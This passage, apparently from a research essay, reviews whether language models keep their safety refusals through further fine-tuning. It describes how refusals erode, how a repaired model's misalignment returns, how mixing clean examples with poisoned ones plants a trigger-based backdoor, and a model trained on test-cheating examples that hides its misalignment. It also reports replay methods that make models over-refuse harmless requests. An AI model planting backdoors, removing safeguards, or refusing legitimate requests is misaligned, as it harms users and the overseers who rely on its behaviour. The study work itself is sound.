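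Looking inside a model can reveal a tendency before it affects any answers. The researchers who repaired GPT-4o with secure code used a tool called a sparse autoencoder to split the model's activity into separate components. One component, which they named the "toxic persona", is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. It became more active even when only 5 percent of the training data was bad and the model still scored zero on the misalignment test. Test scores therefore don't always show which tendencies, good or bad, a model has.

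### Childhood languages after adoption

Children adopted abroad usually lose their first language within months, even if they are as old as nine when they move, according to The Conversation's *When adopted children forget their birth language*. In *Brain imaging of language plasticity in adopted adults* (2003), Christophe Pallier and colleagues tested adult adoptees who were born in Korea and raised in France. The adoptees seemed to have lost Korean completely. They did no better on tests of it than French people who had never been exposed to it, and the two groups' brains responded similarly to Korean sentences.

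Later studies looked for smaller traces. For *Mapping the unconscious maintenance of a lost first language* (2014), Pierce, Klein and colleagues scanned children who had left China at an average age of about 13 months and had heard only French since. When these children listened for differences in Chinese tones, their brain activity resembled that of children who spoke both Chinese and French, and differed from that of children who spoke only French. The adoptees in the French study had been at least three when they moved, so they had heard far more of their first language. The choice of test therefore probably explains the different results better than the amount of early experience does.

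Norrman, Bylund and Thierry (2021), in *Irreversible specialization for speech perception in early international adoptees*, found a trace of the first language without giving participants a task. Adults adopted from China to Sweden watched a silent film while syllables played in the background. Their brains responded more strongly to an unexpected change of Chinese tone than to an unexpected change of Swedish vowel. Native Chinese speakers showed the same pattern, but Swedes didn't. The adoptees' brain waves also suggested that they were inhibiting their response to the tones. This would mean that the old distinction was suppressed rather than replaced, although brain waves are only indirect evidence of inhibition.

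Choi, Cutler and Broersma (2017) provide the clearest evidence of savings in *Early development of abstract language knowledge*. They compared 29 Dutch adults adopted from Korea with 29 other Dutch adults. Both groups practised telling apart three Korean consonants that sound alike to Dutch speakers, in 13 sessions over about 12 days. Both groups started out equally poor, but the adoptees improved faster. Their pronunciation also improved more, according to Korean listeners, although the training didn't include speaking. In a later test of Korean childhood words, however, the adoptees did no better than the others, getting 46 percent right against 48 percent.

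The groups did equally well at telling apart sounds from other languages, so the adoptees weren't just better with speech sounds in general. Those who left Korea before six months of age benefited as much as those who left after 17 months, when they would already have been talking. The adoptees seem to have kept general knowledge of the Korean sound system, formed very early. The words may be gone, or they may also have been easier to relearn, but this study didn't test that. An earlier study of people who had taken Korean classes for about two years found no advantage for adoptees in hearing Korean sounds, so the benefit may be limited to the first stages of relearning.

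### Fears that return

If a rat learns that a tone predicts a shock and then hears the tone many times without one, it stops freezing. Psychologists call this extinction. The fear often comes back after a few weeks of rest, after a single unexpected shock, or when the rat hears the tone somewhere other than where extinction happened. Most researchers therefore think that extinction leaves much of the old fear in place and mainly adds new learning that the tone is now safe. This new learning depends more on the surroundings than the fear does. Something similar happens with word lists. Psychologists reported in 1968 that suppressed associations return once the interference stops, as Palit and colleagues mention.

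The repaired GPT-4o resembles a rat whose fear was learned in one cage and extinguished in another. The model learned to misbehave while writing code, was repaired in ordinary conversation, and misbehaved again when the questions looked like code. Like extinction, safety training may suppress what a model learned in pretraining without removing it. The resemblance doesn't show that the mechanisms are the same, but it is a reason to test a repaired model in the settings where it learned to misbehave.

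### What "overwritten" can mean for a disposition

Training always overwrites weights. When w₁ falls from 0.5 to 0, nothing in the unit records that it was ever 0.5. But a disposition depends on many weights, and some of them may still hold what it requires. It is more useful to ask how much less training a developer would need to restore the disposition than to teach it originally. If restoring refusals takes as many examples as teaching them to a similar model that never had them, then for practical purposes they were erased. If it takes far fewer, some of the old learning remained. Premise 1 is safest in this weaker form: training on one task after another always changes the weights and often blocks access to earlier learning, but how much it destroys varies from case to case.

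Learning that survives but can't be accessed can still be useless in practice. An adoptee who relearns Korean consonants quickly still can't follow a phone call from a relative in Seoul, and a model with intact but inaccessible refusals will still explain how to make a weapon. We naturally say that someone knows a name but can't recall it. But a disposition is a tendency to act, so a model that never refuses in any ordinary situation no longer has the disposition to refuse, even if a probe might find traces of the old training.

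Old learning that remains hidden matters mainly to someone who wants to repair the model. That person has to notice the loss and have access to the weights and suitable examples, and even then the repair may not hold in every setting. A company that accidentally weakened its model's refusals could meet those conditions in an afternoon, but someone who removed the refusals on purpose has no reason to restore them.

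## Do replay and regularization keep a language model's dispositions in place?

Step 5 of the argument from memory is that mechanisms like those in brains would make a language model's dispositions last. Researchers have tested this mostly on the disposition to refuse harmful requests. Replay protects this disposition well, and regularization protects it less reliably. However, a model that keeps refusing harmful requests often also refuses a larger share of harmless ones.

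### How the methods work

The methods differ in which examples they use and in what they preserve. The two-weight unit can show these differences if training on task A stops early, at weights (0.4, 0.4), where the unit's output on A is 0.8 instead of 1. Training on task B alone then lowers w₁ to zero and the output on A to 0.4.

Experience replay minimizes

L_new(w) + β L_old(w)

where L_old is the loss on the stored examples of the old task and β sets how much they count. The unit ends at (0, 1) and gets both tasks right. Its output on A even improves, because the stored examples contain the correct answer.

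Dark experience replay also stores the old model's outputs. In a language model these are the logits, the raw scores for every possible next token. The new training minimizes

L_new(w) + λ × average of ‖f(x; w) − z‖²

over the stored examples, where f(x; w) is the current output for example x and z is the stored one. The unit ends at (0, 0.8), so its output on A stays at 0.8. The method preserves the old model's mistakes along with its learning.

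Gradient projection uses the stored examples to check each update. Let g be the gradient of the new task's loss and g_old the gradient of the loss on the stored examples. If their dot product is negative, a step on the new task would raise the old loss, so the algorithm replaces g with

g − (g · g_old / ‖g_old‖²) g_old

In the unit, g starts at (0.4, 0) and g_old at (−0.2, −0.2), so the projected gradient is (0.2, −0.2). The step lowers w₁ and raises w₂ by the same amount, which leaves the output on A unchanged. The weights again end at (0, 0.8).

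Learning without forgetting needs no old examples. The developer keeps a copy of the old model, runs both models on the new task's inputs and minimizes

L_new(w) + β × average of ‖h(x; w) − h(x; w_old)‖²

where h is the activity of the last hidden layer. The unit has no hidden layer, so the comparison has to use its output. The old output for B's input is 0.4 and the correct one is 0. With equal weight on the two terms, w₁ settles halfway between them, at 0.2.

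| Method | Final weights | Output on A (0.8 before, correct: 1) | Output on B (correct: 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New task alone | (0, 0.4) | 0.4 | 0 |
| Experience replay | (0, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| Dark experience replay | (0, 0.8) | 0.8 | 0 |
| Gradient projection | (0, 0.8) | 0.8 | 0 |
| Learning without forgetting | (0.2, 0.4) | 0.6 | 0.2 |

### Refusals after one round of fine-tuning

Alssum and colleagues compared these methods on Llama-2-7B. They first taught the base model to refuse, using 5,000 harmful requests paired with refusals and 5,000 harmless requests that looked harmful. They then fine-tuned it with LoRA on school mathematics, on judging whether film reviews were positive, or on writing Python code. The methods that need stored examples could reuse 250 safety examples, or 500 for the coding task. The attack success rates are averages over three sets of harmful requests.

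| Method | Attack success after mathematics | Mathematics score | Attack success after reviews | Attack success after code | Code score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0% | 24.8% | 6.2% | 46.4% | 20.7% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 44.8% | 23.8% | 1.6% | 8.7% | 8.5% |
| Model merging | 16.0% | 22.8% | 2.2% | 9.3% | 14.6% |
| Learning without forgetting | 2.7% | 20.4% | 2.1% | 4.3% | 18.9% |
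| Gradient projection | 0.9% | 22.6% | 1.6% | 0.4% | 20.7% |
| Dark experience replay | 0.5% | 22.0% | 0.7% | 0.5% | 18.9% |
| Replay with partial unlearning | 0.2% | 22.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 20.1% |

All three methods that reuse safety examples kept attack success below 2 percent on every task. They usually reduced performance on the new task only slightly, although replay with partial unlearning lowered accuracy on the film reviews from 95.4 to 87.3 percent. Model merging works after training. For each weight, it keeps the larger of the changes from safety training and the new task.

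Elastic weight consolidation, the method that most closely imitates stable synapses, protected refusals least during training on mathematics. It protected them better during training on code, but it blocked much of the new learning.

Learning without forgetting did far better than expected from the two-weight unit, even though none of the mathematics problems required a refusal. A language model may have so many ways to learn mathematics that it can improve while its hidden activity stays almost the same. Holding that activity steady would then also limit changes to the weights that produce refusals.

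### Harmful examples in the new data

Alssum and colleagues next replaced some of the mathematics problems with harmful requests and answers that complied with them. This is a harder test because the new data contradict the refusals. The researchers also tested Lisa, an earlier defence that uses safety examples during fine-tuning.

| Share of harmful examples | Ordinary fine-tuning | Learning without forgetting | Lisa | Dark experience replay |
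|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.0% | 2.8% | 0% | 0.5% |
| 10% | 76.7% | 2.7% | 1.8% | 2.3% |
| 20% | 83.3% | 55.6% | 3.9% | 3.5% |
| 30% | 84.8% | 59.9% | 7.1% | 4.8% |

Dark experience replay worked best at the higher shares of harmful data. It needed few stored examples. With 10 percent harmful data, cutting their number from 250 to 50 raised attack success only from 2.3 to 3.5 percent. Gradient projection did worse than it did on clean data, with attack success of 6.8 to 16.6 percent across the three tasks. When the old and new gradients point in nearly opposite directions, projection removes most of the update.

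Learning without forgetting collapsed between 10 and 20 percent. Its result at 10 percent may be wrong, because its attack success rates in the main comparisons are identical to the decimal with and without harmful data on all three tasks. This could be a copying error.

The protected models also refused more harmless requests. In the runs with 10 percent harmful data, the model trained on mathematics with dark experience replay refused 14.4 percent of harmless requests that looked harmful, compared with 18.0 percent for Lisa, 3.0 percent for learning without forgetting and 1.3 percent for ordinary fine-tuning. These comparisons don't show whether replay created the over-refusal or preserved what the original safety training had caused. Distinguishing the two requires measuring the model before fine-tuning too.

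### Staying close to the old model

Learning without Forgetting may work because it keeps the model's outputs on the new task close to those it gave before training on that task. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) presents evidence that this kind of closeness predicts how much a model forgets.

The researchers used two methods to train a language model with 3 billion weights on mathematics, science questions and the use of software tools. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates supplied answers. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers and learns from whether they are correct. The researchers trained dozens of models with different settings to compare the methods at equal performance on the new task. Reinforcement learning left the model's older abilities almost unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning damaged them, most sharply during the mathematics training.

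To measure how far a model has moved, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two sets of probabilities, P and Q:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) log(P(y)/Q(y))

The sum covers every possible answer y, and the result is zero if P and Q are identical. In one experiment by Shenfeld and colleagues, a small network had to label a picture of an even digit with any even digit. Suppose the old network, shown a 4, gives "4" a probability of 0.5, "8" 0.1 and "9" 0.4. Reinforcement learning removes the wrong answer but keeps the ratio between "4" and "8", so their probabilities become 0.83 and 0.17. Supervised training on the label "8" raises the probability of "8" to 1. Both networks now always answer correctly, but KL(new‖old) is 0.51 for the first and 2.30 for the second. Shenfeld and colleagues also prove that, under simplified conditions, reinforcement learning reaches the correct solution with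 the smallest KL(new‖old).

The divergence with the two models swapped, KL(old‖new), accounted for 96 percent of the variation in forgetting in the small network and 71 percent in the language models. Change in the weights, scaled by the Fisher information, accounted for only 58 percent in the small network. Elastic weight consolidation penalizes a similar quantity, so it may do poorly because that quantity is only loosely related to forgetting.

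The advantage of reinforcement learning seems to come from the answers the model trains on. When the researchers gave the small network the correct labels closest to its old outputs, supervised training caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. But their tests of older abilities covered areas such as general knowledge, common sense and programming, and did not measure refusals. Staying close to the old outputs would also help little if the reward favoured harmful answers, since even the closest solution would then be harmful.

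### Penalties and gentler examples

A developer can enforce closeness directly by adding a KL penalty to the loss. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, tested such a penalty on models that learned general instructions, mathematics, medical questions and reading comprehension in turn. They also tested their own method, which trains only on the 20% of new examples whose gradients are closest to the median length. The length of an example's gradient measures how strongly that example would change the model. The first three columns of figures show attack success on one set of harmful requests, averaged over the four stages. The last column shows attack success on a second, more varied set.

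| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B, second set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 36.7% | 44.2% | 16.6% | 27.8% |
| Random selection of examples | 31.1% | 31.9% | 11.8% | 17.2% |
| KL penalty | 33.5% | 43.6% | 17.8% | 27.7% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 17.4% | 40.2% | 14.1% | 31.0% |
| Separate directions for each task | 16.5% | 23.3% | 6.8% | 10.0% |
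| Examples with moderate gradients | 10.2% | 18.3% | 6.0% | 5.0% |

The KL penalty made almost no difference. It may have been too weak, because models that stayed closer to the safety-trained version were safer. After training on the general instructions alone, the Llama model had a divergence from that version of 0.14 and an attack success rate of 15.1 percent with high-gradient examples. With moderate-gradient examples, the figures were 0.06 and 4.9 percent.

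Elastic weight consolidation halved attack success in one Qwen model and had a small effect in the other. Bach and colleagues write that it made the Llama model less safe, but their figures show that attack success fell slightly on the first set of requests, from 44.2 to 40.2 percent. It rose only on the second set, by less than the reported spread of the results. Together with Alssum and colleagues' results, these findings show that the method can help preserve refusals, but not reliably.

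Giving each task its own directions in the weights worked better. This resembles how learning different skills strengthened mostly different dendritic spines in mice. In Qwen2.5-7B, though, the method lowered average performance on the tasks from 59.1 to 55.7 percent.

Selecting examples requires no safety data. Some of the benefit comes from training on less data, since random selection also helped, but selecting examples with moderate gradients helped much more. The examples with the largest gradients were mostly harmless ones with very short answers, such as classification questions, which differ from a chat model's wordy style. This doesn't fully fit Alssum and colleagues' finding that training on film reviews, a task with only two possible answers, did much less damage than training on mathematics. Short answers may matter less than how much a task differs from what the model already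 does.

### Replayed refusals and matched outputs

Experience replay and dark experience replay both reuse old examples but preserve different things. In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) tested the two methods separately and together. They trained Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B chat models on code, German summaries and science questions, in all six orders.

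Without protection, the models ended every sequence less safe than they began. Average attack success rose from 52.1 to 68.7 percent for Mistral and from 5.8 to 33.5 percent for Llama. When Llama learned the science questions first, its attack success was 10.4 percent after that stage, but when it learned them last, it ended at an average of 47.7 percent. The harm a dataset does therefore depends on what the model learned before it, so testing each dataset on a fresh model could be misleading.

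For replay, the researchers mixed 500 stored examples into the 5,000 for each task. The stored examples were 350 harmful requests with refusals and 150 harmless requests with helpful answers. The table shows averages over three of the task orders. Over-refusal is the share of particularly difficult harmless requests that the model refused.

| Training | Mistral: attack success | Mistral: over-refusal | Llama: attack success | Llama: over-refusal |
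|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 52.1% | 13.0% | 5.8% | 72.4% |
| No protection | 69.6% | 3.9% | 38.3% | 11.1% |
| Replayed refusals and answers | 1.0% | 66.4% | 1.2% | 77.2% |
| Matching the old outputs | 46.7% | 18.1% | 4.9% | 74.9% |
| Both | 7.1% | 60.5% | 1.4% | 72.3% |

Matching the old outputs kept each model roughly as it was. Mistral still answered almost half of the harmful requests. Llama stayed safe but still refused most of the difficult harmless requests, a fault that ordinary fine-tuning would have largely removed. The same method looked much better in Alssum and colleagues' experiment because their model had just learned to refuse almost everything harmful. Matching old outputs also left the two-weight unit's output on A at 0.8.

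Replaying the refusals made both models safer than they had been at the start. The stored refusals came from a public dataset, not from the models' own safety training, so replay partly taught the models new behavior. Both models also extended this behavior to harmless requests. Mistral's refusal rate on the difficult harmless requests rose from 13.0 to 66.4 percent, and Llama's on an easier set rose from 4.8 to 24.9 percent. When the researchers used both kinds of replay on Mistral and made half of the stored examples harmless, over-refusal fell by 11 to 15 percentage points, but attack success rose by 1 to 6 points.

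Scores on the three new tasks were similar whichever method the researchers used, so they gave no warning of the over-refusal.

The same trade-off appeared with SafeLoRA, which projects the finished weight changes onto directions associated with safety training. In Llama it reduced attack success from 38.3 to 20.3 percent, but raised over-refusal from 11.1 to 43.7 percent. It didn't help Mistral at the same setting.

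### The same refusals from a different mechanism

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also looked at what happened inside the models. Earlier research had found that a single direction in a model's internal activity controls much of its refusing. To find it, researchers average the activity for harmful requests and subtract the average for harmless ones. If r̂ is that direction, scaled to length 1, they can remove it from any pattern of activity x:

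x′ = x − (r̂ · x) r̂

If the average activity of two neurons is (3, 1) for harmful requests and (1, 1) for harmless ones, the direction is (1, 0), and removing it sets the first neuron's activity to zero.

The models that changed this direction least were not the safest, so preserving it does not explain what kept a model safe. In Mistral, matching outputs left a cosine of 0.976 between the old and new directions, but 46.7 percent of attacks succeeded. With replayed refusals, the cosine was 0.718 and only 1.0 percent of attacks succeeded. Unprotected fine-tuning changed the direction about as much as replay did, with a cosine of 0.737, but made the model less safe.

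Removing the direction from the original Llama model eliminated 69 percent of its refusals. After training with matched outputs, removing it eliminated 71 percent, so the model apparently still used the old mechanism. After training with replayed refusals, removal eliminated only 6 percent, even when the researchers used the new model's own direction. The model still refused, but it seems to have learned another way to do so. The experiment examined only one layer and 60 requests, so the mechanism could also have moved to a different layer or direction.

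### Several preferences in turn

Most of these experiments protect refusals while a model learns ordinary skills. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *LifeAlign*, instead taught models six sets of preferences in turn, including helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness. Each example pairs a preferred answer with a rejected one, and the loss is

−(1 − σ(r))² log σ(r)

Here r measures how much more the model has come to favour the preferred answer since training began, and σ maps r to a value between 0 and 1. The factor (1 − σ(r))² is 0.25 when σ(r) is 0.5 and 0.01 when it is 0.9, so examples the model has already learned well have little effect. The method also replays old examples. After each stage, it splits the change in the weights into a part that overlaps with earlier changes and a part that doesn't, and halves the overlapping part.

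Li and colleagues compare that last step to memory consolidation. Scores on earlier preferences fell on average by 13.4 points with ordinary training, 8.8 with elastic weight consolidation and 4.5 with simple replay, but rose by 0.9 with LifeAlign. LifeAlign's final average was 37.7, close to the 38.0 of a model trained on all six sets together.

Two of the three scores Li and colleagues used count how many words and phrases an answer shares with a reference answer, and the third is another model's rating. A model could score well by keeping the style of its old answers, so these scores measure something narrower than the retention of "previously learned values" that Li and colleagues describe.

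### Misalignment that finds another route

Regularization can also target unwanted changes inside a model. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) describes a method that identifies a few internal features behind emergent misalignment and penalizes changes that strengthen them during fine-tuning. Across six kinds of training data, the method reduced misalignment by up to 95 percent without harming performance on the new task. But with longer training the misalignment returned, apparently through other features or layers.

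This resembles the Llama model that still refused after researchers removed its refusal direction. A network can produce the same behaviour in several ways, so protecting or blocking one of them may not determine what the model does. A method can therefore pass a test after a short run and fail after a longer one.

### Clean data that creates a backdoor

Adding good examples to doubtful data can make the mixture more harmful, contrary to the assumption behind replay. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports cases where bad data had almost no effect on its own, but adding clean examples gave the model a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off.

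In one experiment, a model instructed to answer in German wrote 5,000 lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The lists contained no German, and a copy of the model trained on them never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the instruction. A copy trained on the mixture answered in German to 72 percent of the test prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

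The two-weight unit shows how this can happen. Here the first input represents the kind of task and the second represents the trigger. A poisoned example contains both and has the unwanted trait, so its input is (1, 1) and its output is 1. A clean example has the input (1, 0) and the output 0. These are the same examples as tasks A and B. Training on the poisoned examples alone gives weights of (0.5, 0.5), so the task and the trigger contribute equally to the trait. Adding the clean examples moves the weights to (0, 1). This is the same change that lets interleaved learning recover task A, but here it creates a backdoor, because the trigger alone now produces the full trait.

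In Clarke and colleagues' own model, the signal from the task is much stronger than the signal from the trigger, so poison alone teaches almost nothing about the trigger. The share of the trait that the trigger produces in an unrelated conversation is

1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q n_c))

where n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q is their similarity, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c set how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the trigger. With the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples give a share of 3 percent. Adding 100,000 clean examples of the same kind raises it to 76 percent.

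The effect on misalignment was smaller. The poisoned examples showed a model cheating on the tests for small tasks, under a prompt saying that passing the test was its only goal. After training on these examples alone, the model gave misaligned answers 6.7 percent of the time under that prompt, compared with 4.3 percent before training. When four-fifths of the examples were the model's own honest answers to similar tasks under an ordinary prompt, the rate under the test-passing prompt rose to 15.7 percent. The rate was only 4.5 percent under the ordinary prompt, so the misalignment was hidden much as it was in the repaired GPT-4o. With school mathematics as the clean data, the rate under the test-passing prompt was 6.0 percent, so the clean examples have to resemble the bad ones to produce the larger increase.

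Replayed refusals resemble the harmful examples that someone might slip into a company's fine-tuning data. If those examples all contained the same unusual phrase, replay could teach the model to refuse except when it sees the phrase. The harmful data in Alssum and colleagues' experiment had no such trigger, so its low attack success rates don't rule this out.

Where the clean examples go matters. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) reports that placing some clean answers under the trigger prompt weakened the unwanted trait in every experiment. In the unit, this adds examples with the input (1, 1) and the output 0, which lower the weight on the trigger again. But a developer has to know the trigger to use this remedy.

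### How much of the gap this closes

For refusals, step 5 holds under fairly narrow conditions. A few hundred safety examples will usually preserve a small chat model's refusals while it learns mathematics, though it may also refuse more harmless requests. The experiments trained models with 2 to 9 billion weights on one to six tasks, mostly using LoRA. They used other models to judge the answers, and the harmful requests mostly came from fixed lists rather than attacks adapted to the model. Nobody has tested these methods on anything close to the decades of varied learning through which a person keeps their values.

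The methods also depend on the person doing the training, who needs old examples, or at least a copy of the old model, and has to decide which dispositions to protect. Someone who downloads a model to remove its refusals can train it without these methods.

A brain, in contrast, consolidates memories without anyone choosing the examples. Some artificial networks come closer to this. In *A Neural Network Model of Complementary Learning Systems* (Jun, Marupudi and colleagues, 2025), one part of the network stores compressed codes for 5 percent of the pictures it has seen. Given random noise, it produces old patterns, which the researchers mix with new pictures. After learning ten handwritten digits two at a time, the network scored 89.7 percent, compared with 67.8 percent without replay and 95.6 percent when it learned all the digits together. The network doesn't need to keep all the old pictures,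 but the researchers still decided when it stored codes and when it replayed them. Recognizing digits is also much simpler than deciding which requests to refuse.

Even perfect replay would preserve only what its examples and tests capture. Someone who cares about preventing harm can usually tell a question about poisoning a neighbour from one about keeping a dog away from poisonous plants. A model that refuses both has kept a response to alarming words, which is useful but isn't what we mean by a value. The over-refusal in these experiments suggests that replay often strengthens that response more than it strengthens the model's judgment about harm.

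A better test would try to protect a broad disposition, such as honesty, by replaying examples from only a few settings. Researchers could train a model on mathematics while replaying examples of a model admitting mistakes in its code, then check whether it still told a user that a business plan was bad or admitted that it had invented a quotation. If it stayed honest only in conversations about code, replay would have preserved a habit. Researchers would have a stronger case for comparing the model's honesty with a human value if it also survived in settings missing from the replayed examples.
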